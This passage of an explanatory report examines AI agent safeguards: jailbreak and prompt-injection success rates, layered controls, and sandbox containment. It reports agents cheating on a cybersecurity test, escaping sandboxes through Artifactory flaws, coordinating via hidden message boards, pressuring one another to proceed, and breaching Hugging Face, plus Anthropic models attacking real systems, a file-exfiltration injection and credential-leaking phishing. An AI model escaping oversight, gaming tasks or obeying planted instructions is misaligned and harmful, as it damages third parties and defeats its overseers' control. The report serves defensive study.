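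Assuming that false alarms are independent probably overstates how many tasks they interrupt. An agent that works for a security company will read about attacks all day and set off the same false alarm repeatedly, while an agent that books hotels may never do so. The interruptions then fall on fewer tasks, but the affected customers may find the agent unusable. The consequences also vary, from usually a single retry after a block in auto mode to the loss of all work so far when a filter ends the session.

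### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Nearly all of the recall figures above come from fixed tests, which run every guard on prompts written in advance. Real attackers can adapt to a defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads the response and revises the next attempt can learn where a defence is weak. A fixed test therefore measures how well a filter handles known attacks. This is useful because many attackers only copy what they find online, but it doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

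Defences that do very well on fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), two defences that held the attack success rate on AgentDojo to as little as 1% against fixed attacks let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. Both defences changed the main model's prompt, so the figures do not apply directly to trained classifiers.

Newer models show the same pattern at lower risk. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful aims. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks, including nearly all fixed attacks that used disguised text. Most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

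### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's ability to adapt. The figures for successive Claude models come from different tests, so the table is only a rough guide to progress.

| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
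| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given here | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan agent benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. Anthropic published the Opus 4.7 result in May 2026. That result measures the model and its defences together, including what the model learned in training, so we can't tell from it how much any filter contributed.

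In tests of Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a cut of about a quarter. That reduction is useful, but it falls far short of a security boundary. In the coding test, no attack succeeded even without safeguards, which suggests that the agent's setting can matter more than the filter.

The success rate after many attempts also can't be calculated reliably from the rate for one, so buyers should ask for it. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 tries. The measured figure was 63%, apparently because some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

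Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In October, OpenAI reported a prompt injection result of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol. The two companies used different tests, so these results don't show which model is safer.

### A harmful request from the right person

Filters also have a limit that better recall would not remove. The clearest example is the phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, in which Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A researcher emailed a colleague asking for help with an ordinary-looking task, and the attached prompt hid the harmful instruction among routine steps.

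Anthropic's model-level defences judge an action largely by whether the user wanted it. This makes sense when an instruction is planted in a web page, because it conflicts with what the user asked for. Here the user had submitted the instruction, so the defences had no conflict to detect. A filter could not tell this employee from one moving credentials on purpose, and Anthropic observes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

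The exercise tested one prompt and one model, so 24 out of 25 is not an estimate of how often phishing works on agents. The exercise does show that a filter's recall on a benchmark can be irrelevant to an attack. The prompt was harmful because of who had written it, and that information was in the employee's inbox, outside the text that any filter received.

The team later posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The team then added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

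### What would settle the question

A shared test with adaptive attackers would do most to narrow the disagreement. Every guard would face the same attackers, with the same number of attempts, on prompts that no guard developer had seen. The test would set all guards to the same false alarm rate, as Karne does, so that none could win by blocking everything. It would also need a written policy, so that a guard does not lose points for a category it never covered, and should include tool results as well as chat messages. If a guard still caught nearly everything under those conditions, the critics would have to soften their position, at least for the kinds of harm the policy covers.

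False alarm rates from real use are also missing. Anthropic and Uber publish figures close to this for their own guardrails, but each company chose its own definition of a false alarm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the model's safeguards block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks that have both good and bad uses. If they block a security engineer's legitimate task, one company might count that as a false alarm, while another might consider the filter to be working as intended.

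Recall is much harder to measure in deployment. In the example with 100,000 messages, the filter passes 98,911, of which 10 are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 30,000 passed messages to find three. To estimate the false alarm rate, they would need to read only the 1,089 that the filter flagged. Companies can therefore easily measure false alarms on their own traffic and have little excuse for withholding the figures, but reliable figures for recall will have to come from tests.

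## Do combined layers catch what a single one misses?

A filter that misses one attack in ten is easier to accept if another control catches what it lets through. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), each layer handles a different kind of failure and partly covers the gaps in the others. Chu recommends several independent controls for the same reason. Some evidence for this view comes from ClawKeeper, a three-layer protection system for OpenClaw, an always-on agent that runs on the user's own computer. In its developers' tests (*ClawKeeper*, 2026), it beat the best single defence by 15 to 45 percentage points in each of seven task categories, and no rival covered more than three of them.

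Sceptics reply that layers may share weaknesses, so an attack that gets past one could also get past the rest. An action may also take a route that has no controls. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers fail independently enough to give real assurance.

### Separating the agent's duties

Accounting has an old rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents. Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions after checking the approval again, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. The gate, its rules and the log are outside the area where the agent can write.

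The agent can send the gate a structured request that names the operation type, the full file path and the arguments. The gate then doesn't have to interpret a shell command, which is where AgentWall went wrong. Each approval works only once, and only for the exact file contents the gate examined. If a script changes after approval, the executor should refuse to run it.

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing tested eight variants of the system, from no controls to the full set. The attack success rates below cover the five directly comparable variants and the 117 disguised operations that could run.

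| Controls in place | Attack success rate | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, and a check that the approved file is unchanged | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Only the last two steps in the table add just one control each, so they are the best evidence of what one layer contributes. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. The file check stopped none of them, but it raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Testing only disguised commands would have missed this benefit.

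The sandbox always comes last, so the results show what it adds to the gate but not what the gate would add to a sandbox. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of normal tasks, 6 out of 54. Jing traces them to folders where the gate permits work but the sandbox does not allow writing. Matching the two layers' lists of allowed folders would probably remove some of these refusals without weakening either control.

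### Models told to seek approval

Jing also tested whether an instruction could replace the gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra received a system prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases.

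Jing's headline figures, including the 78.1%, count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. A model that followed the instruction and asked would therefore score the same as one that went straight ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused outright, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls. The result is strong evidence against relying on a prompt when no person is there to answer, but weaker evidence that the models ignored the instruction.

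The same counting rule applies to Jing's own system, so its 7.7% is a cautious figure. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 5, permitted 89.8% of disguised operations. The models judged a smaller sample than the full system did, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### A rerun and four defects

The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation. For the full benchmark, Jing simulated how the sandbox should behave, then reran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of those 66 (7.6%) succeeded.

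The close match between 7.6% and 7.7% is mostly luck. The simulation predicted that five of the 94 attacks would succeed, but a different five did. It was based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace also blocks deletions there, which was not always true.

A separate comparison is better evidence that the sandbox matters. In 88 usable pairs of runs, with the real sandbox on and then off, the sandbox stopped 45 attacks that ran without it, and no attack ran only when the sandbox was on.

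The benchmark also exposed four programming defects that design review had missed:

- An error in the code made the gate refuse some structured requests automatically, so the system looked stricter when part of it was broken.
- The log lost about 10% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31% with eight.
- The executor did not confirm that a file still had the contents the gate had approved. In two of seven tests, a file changed after approval ran and deleted a decoy.
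- An approval could be used more than once.

Jing fixed all four. The last two were at the handover between the gate and the executor, where someone reviewing either component alone could easily miss them. Each added layer creates another handover, so a layered system needs tests that run an action through every layer and check what happened to the files.

Jing is the only author, designed both the system and the attacks, and ran everything on one Windows computer. I trust the exact percentages less than the finding that the sandbox added a lot to the gate.

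### Actions that reach no control

A layer can only catch an action that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with none. The routes fall into nine families, including work inside the harness's own process, programs the agent starts, network connections, tool calls, delegation to other agents, and scheduled jobs.

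| Placement | Routes checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | The full request |
| The same, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1, with 1 more blocked | The full request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other outgoing connections blocked | 3, with 1 more blocked | The full request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
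| Harness checks and a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The table leaves out routes whose coverage depends on how a company sets up its system. It shows a trade-off between how much information a control gets about an action's purpose and how many actions it covers. A gateway receives the whole request, so it can identify an agent's request to refund a particular order, but it misses actions that don't go through it. The kernel handles nearly every action, but a control there detects only that some process opened a file or a connection. It can't identify which tool call was responsible, and it also records activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

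Controls placed above the kernel all miss the same five routes, one from each of these families: work inside the harness's process, programs the agent starts, network connections, scheduled jobs, and exchanges with tool servers that are not tool calls. A company could install every gateway and permission check in the table and still have no control on these routes.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds detail but not coverage. This is true for the five routes that the harness checks cover, but their table doesn't support it in general, because a gateway that blocks other outgoing connections would close off a sixth. The original table also lists two routes as possibly covered by a gateway alone but as uncovered when harness checks are added to it. That looks like a mistake, since adding a second control should not stop the first from working.

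The experiments covered only 4 of the 15 routes, and only one of the five that escape. Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions, with no language model choosing them, and compared each control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. Harness checks with a gateway covered all 7 tool calls, but the other 8 actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked 7 of those 8 actions but missed every tool call, because it monitors only certain kernel events. The two arrangements never ran together, but combined they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

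This is the clearest published example of layers covering each other's gaps. However, "checked" means only that a control had an opportunity to allow or block, so a badly written policy could still have allowed all 14.

Joining the two kinds of record is one way to ease the trade-off. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which matches the agent's messages and tool calls with kernel events and has a language model review the resulting sequence. In ten scenarios its developers built, AScope had an F1 score of 85.3% for identifying the components involved in an attack and 66.7% for identifying the attack's complete path. It could help a security team investigate an incident, but ten scenarios are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

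### Which layers miss the same attacks

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on shared blind spots. The study tested the rules from AgentTrust (Yang's own checker) and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous, and recorded every layer's verdict on every action.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of the dangerous actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got past, almost five times as many.

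Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers, n = ln P / ln g, where P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The value would be 2 if the two layers were independent and 1 if they missed exactly the same actions.

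| Layers | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.9 to 2.1 |

By this measure, a company gets more independence by combining one judge with a set of rules than by using four judges. Buying the judges from different companies hardly helps. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek together counted as about 1.3 independent layers.

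By the same formula, LlamaFirewall's two scanners are equivalent to about 1.7 layers against the AgentDojo attacks that succeed without defences. That value falls between the one for two judges and the one for a judge combined with a set of rules.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud systems, which cut their misses by a fifth, but the judges together already stopped every dangerous action the rules newly caught. Adding the original rules to three judges caught 17 to 28 of the 19 to 32 actions that all three had missed, while adding a fourth judge instead caught 0 to 13.

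Independent layers can still be weak. On actions involving cloud services, which the original rules were not written for, the rules missed 53%, so they let through about half of what a judge missed. On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most of the cases, and the rules' and judges' misses overlapped considerably more. Yang developed AgentTrust's rules on the scenarios in two of the three main collections, so those results probably overstate how well the rules work.

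The study also included no attacks adapted to the layers, so the average overlap is a poor guide to how well the layers would stop an attacker who knows them.

The results depend on what happens when a layer refers an action to a person. One judge referred 47 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the person stops all of them and 9.8% if the person stops none, and five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on which was assumed. The table counts referrals as misses, which is the safer assumption given how readily Claude Code's users approve what they are asked to approve.

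### Testing the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, let an attacker adapt to the defences. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023, with seven layers and attacked each layer separately, then the complete stack. One layer, a version of Llama Guard, provided almost all the protection, reducing the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference on their own.

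A test without the guard model measured how well the six weaker layers worked together. If the layers failed independently, the success rate for attacks predicted from their individual results would be 47%. The measured rate was 57%, so combining the layers achieved less than half of the expected improvement over the best single layer.

The full stack also raised more false alarms than its layers did separately. Tested one at a time, the seven layers refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Some layers alter the prompt or the conditions under which the model replies, so later layers receive different text than they did when tested alone.

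The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. A second method, which used a language model to rewrite the requests, got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A stack that relies on one strong layer can therefore look much safer than it is if it is tested against only one kind of attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found no two layers that failed together more than two runs of the same attack did without defences. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Yang similarly attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' shared misses to some actions being hard for every judge. A different kind of layer may not help much with these requests and actions.

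### Changing one layer at a time

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw and on SeClaw, a version with added defences, keeping the model the same across the two platforms. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 70% on OpenClaw to 22% on SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was already about 22% on OpenClaw and hardly changed on SeClaw.

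The added defences and Claude's own resistance seem to stop many of the same attacks, and neither stops the remaining fifth. Karne found a similar overlap between guard models and the model they protect. Part of GPT-5.4's improvement came from SeClaw removing features, such as one way of loading plugins, which made the agent less capable.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026), a much smaller study, tested a refusal filter and a set of usage limits separately, then combined them with two further controls. The filter stopped the jailbreaks and system prompt leaks, the usage limits stopped excessive consumption, and only the full set protected the list of tools. This supports using layers with separate duties, but the targets were simple simulations, and Maiorano partly determined the result by choosing which control each one lacked. The usage limits also appeared to prevent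 leaks of sensitive data, but only because they cut off the test before it reached the leak.

The studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. Jing's sandbox and Yang's rules both caught many attacks that a different kind of control had missed. Adding more judges, more text filters or more defences around an already resistant model helped much less. None of the studies supports multiplying the miss rates of similar layers, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that a stack's performance shouldn't be calculated from its parts at all.

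### What a decisive test would record

To settle the disagreement, a test would have to record which layers miss each attack. Ordinary logs don't show this because the first layer to block an action usually ends the process, so later layers never check it. Yang's approach of collecting every layer's verdict works for rules and judges, but testing a sandbox requires running the same attack with the sandbox on and off, as Jing did. A sensor in the kernel could also record actions that no layer checked.

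As with text filters, the test would also need adaptive attackers, a count of false alarms, and a stated rule for actions referred to a person. It would have to be large, because even Yang's 560 dangerous actions produced only 7 to 14 shared misses for each pairing of the rules with a judge, too few to establish that the two were independent. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would share about five misses in 5,000 attacks.

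## Can a sandbox hold a capable agent?

Jing's sandbox stopped most of the attacks that had got past every other control. But those attacks were commands written in advance, and none came from an agent looking for a flaw in the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found such flaws and went on to break into another company.

Security engineers draw different conclusions from cases like this. Some think careful isolation works and that the recent failures were ordinary engineering mistakes that a competent team can fix, such as a shared service with too much access or a test machine left connected to the internet. Others largely agree about what went wrong but expect capable agents to keep finding new mistakes, because every large system contains some and an agent can search for them continuously.

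### What the agents were meant to do

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published with it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve an answer called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block such work in its products. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

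The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted, instead of going to public websites. Artifactory was connected to the internet so that it could fetch the packages. This is a reasonable design, but it meant that the sandboxes' isolation depended on Artifactory refusing everything except package downloads. Artifactory had flaws that its developer, JFrog, did not know about, and the agents found several of them and used them to reach the open internet.

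Agents in separate runs also shared Artifactory through a single login that let them store files as well as download packages. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another there, without needing to exploit any flaw. In the first note, an agent asked whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

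| Date (2026) | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the notes and reaching the internet | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic | Staff rebuilt it and blocked the known routes, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
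| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected it to the breach a day later |

The staff who investigated on 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash eight days later did not know the message board existed or understand its importance. Part of the failure was therefore organisational, and a stronger sandbox would not have fixed that part.

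The July repair is more troubling for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with patches. Staff removed the shared login, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told JFrog about the one that had given agents administrator access. On 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had used a different weakness to get back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

### The harm, and how little the agents gained

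The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. They found login details that its users had accidentally made public and combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one server and copied four private code repositories.

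Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute, according to its post-mortem as summarised in InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox*. The agents took 136 production keys. Hugging Face found that they were looking for five datasets with ExploitGym solutions and had not touched customer data. However, OpenAI reports that they downloaded a private file from a user's account that belonged to another cybersecurity test. Both reports can be true only if Hugging Face does not count such test material as customer data.

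The attack started where there were no safety filters. When Hugging Face tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, the models' filters rejected the logs because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

The breach did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checks how an agent gets the flag, so they kept looking for a proper solution to copy, although OpenAI's version had no such check. The tasks themselves also contributed, because an agent that can't finish its task and won't give up has a strong reason to probe the sandbox for weaknesses. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

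### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and locked away the research model's weights. It now runs risky code in virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and a second, independent set around the whole cluster. It also monitors the reasoning and actions of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run in June.

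Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

OpenAI also tested what its ordinary product safeguards would have done. In some experiments, giving the models the instructions and harness from its products reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the run after the June alert.

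A company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to switch off the product's filters. The sandbox then has to contain a model that has been told to attack something, with the least help from other layers of defense.

### A second escape and the November rules

On 20 September, after OpenAI had made many of these changes, another agent got out of its sandbox. During a training task that involved searching for information, it used the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers.

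This case supports both sides. The agent found another connection that nobody had thought of as a way out. But the September episode lasted less than three hours, and the agent's access was limited. In the spring and summer, nearly eight weeks passed between the first internet access through Artifactory and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the rules that followed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains its frontier models with no internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and automatically stops the job. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers, so that staff can find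 weaknesses before a model in training does.

A separate system can halt any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. The halt happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into an experiment. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, so the automatic stop for internet access may be more important than the speed of the manual one.

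OpenAI has invested heavily in isolation, but it partly agrees with the sceptics. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation alone cannot confine a highly capable model.

### Anthropic's tests had no barrier to break

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which their models accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

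Anthropic's cases differ because the models did not have to defeat a sandbox. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test systems to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

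These incidents are the clearest support for the view that the failures were engineering mistakes, because checking the connection before each test would have prevented all four without any advance in isolation technology. They also show how much a test can depend on that one check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that took this evidence seriously might have stopped even with the connection open.

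In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up removing internet access, although OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier and Anthropic's test systems had lacked one.

### Two failures in Anthropic's products

Anthropic has also had failures in products that customers use. The virtual machine in Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this connection to steal files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic let the files through because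 their destination was on its approved list.

Anthropic fixed this by having a proxy inspect requests to its service and pass only those that carry the session's own credential. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Approving an address now no longer means approving every account reachable through it.

The other failure was in Claude Code. When a developer opens a project, the program asks whether to trust the folder. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, Claude Code read some of the project's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands that ran automatically. A developer who opened a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run the stranger's code without agreeing to anything. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Each time,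 it changed Claude Code to wait for the user's agreement before reading or running anything from the project. Anthropic advises other developers to treat a newly opened project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

Neither failure involved a break in the established isolation software, which Anthropic has found dependable. In Cowork, the failure was in a proxy that Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic concludes that the layer a company builds for itself is usually the weakest.

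The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and Modal confirmed that its own isolation had held. But Artifactory was an established commercial product that OpenAI had not written. Artifactory, Anthropic's proxy and the code that read project settings were separate from the isolation software, and each let through something that should have been stopped. A buyer who asks only which virtual machine a product uses will not find weaknesses in these other components.

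Some established isolation also failed at OpenAI. On 9 July, two agents broke out of the inner sandbox and took control of the virtual machine around it. The network controls then blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, so that agent had to go through Artifactory. Anthropic's record comes from its own products, where the agents were mostly trying to help their users, so it is weaker evidence of how well the same software would contain a strong model with a reason to get out.

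### How well models escape in tests

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure this ability (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). In each of its 18 tasks, a model works inside a container that has a deliberate weakness. The weaknesses are all publicly known and range from careless settings to old flaws in the operating system's kernel. The model is told to escape but not what the weakness is, and it succeeds if it reads a particular file outside the container. A virtual machine surrounds the container, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

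In the first round, the best models escaped in about half of their attempts, nearly always on the easier tasks, and none solved the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. Within two months of publication, the team tested Claude Mythos Preview, which escaped at least once on every task.

The newer models did improve, but by less than those two results suggest. They could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, and escaping at least once in several attempts is easier than escaping on an average attempt. Mythos Preview also failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues point out that a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's run.

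Every container in the benchmark has a known flaw, so a perfect score shows that a model can find and exploit such flaws, but not that it could escape from a container with no known flaws. The benchmark also doesn't test escapes from virtual machines. The results still matter to operators because settings like the easier ones are common in development tools and hastily built prototypes. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

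While building the benchmark, the team also found that models had escaped in four ways nobody had planned, in some cases using default login details the researchers had left in place. If specialists building a containment test make such mistakes, other teams will too.

Virtual machines are usually recommended when a container isn't enough. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, writes in Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that using an ordinary one to contain an agent "won't work." The post quotes a tester whose agent, running GPT 5.6-Cyber, escaped so often that the tester had no doubt left. The tester blamed the many features of a general-purpose virtual machine, each of which adds code that might contain a flaw. A reader's comment on the post quotes what appears to be the same tester on Firecracker, a microVM with very few features. The agent froze the machine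 but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time.

That result favours careful engineering, since a smaller target was much harder to attack. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, is less comforting. It reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI ran these authorised attacks to strengthen its defences before resuming training, but the agents found these weaknesses after months of work by people who had strong reasons to get the isolation right.

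### Separate sandboxes, shared services

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through any service they share. His main example is the message board in Artifactory. Most discussion of sandboxes focuses instead on whether a single agent can escape its sandbox.

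Each agent's sandbox allowed it to use Artifactory, and a check on any single agent in the early weeks would have found it reading and writing files with a login that OpenAI had provided. The danger came from the agents' combined use of Artifactory, because one agent's notes became another's instructions and a discovery in one run was available to all the others.

Agents that share what they find can be much more likely to escape. Suppose an escape requires three different flaws, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding each one. A single agent will find all three about once in a million runs. Among 1,000 agents that cannot communicate, the chance that any one of them finds all three is about 0.1%. If they can share what they find, the chance that the group finds all three is above 99.9%. These numbers are invented, and real agents running the same model would tend to find the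 same flaws, but the effect of sharing would still be large. Groups of this size are realistic, since OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem.

Shared services can also change what an agent is willing to do. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a message on a shared board telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An evaluation that tests each agent alone could miss this influence, because the agent that paused might have passed.

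Green also mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, in which planted text makes an agent copy that text to places where other agents will read it. As of September, nobody had seen one outside a test. One could spread without breaking out of any sandbox, as long as there was a place where one agent could write and another could read, such as a shared code repository, a company chat or a package store.

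An operator can limit this by giving each agent its own copy of a service, or by making shared services read-only. Neither is always possible. Companies often deploy several agents so that they can work together. OpenAI believes that training its models to collaborate through an approved tool led them to look for unapproved ones.

### What it costs to close the gaps

A sandbox does not have to be perfect to be useful. Fewer connections, quick patching and constant monitoring would each have prevented part of the Hugging Face incident, and together they might have prevented all of it.

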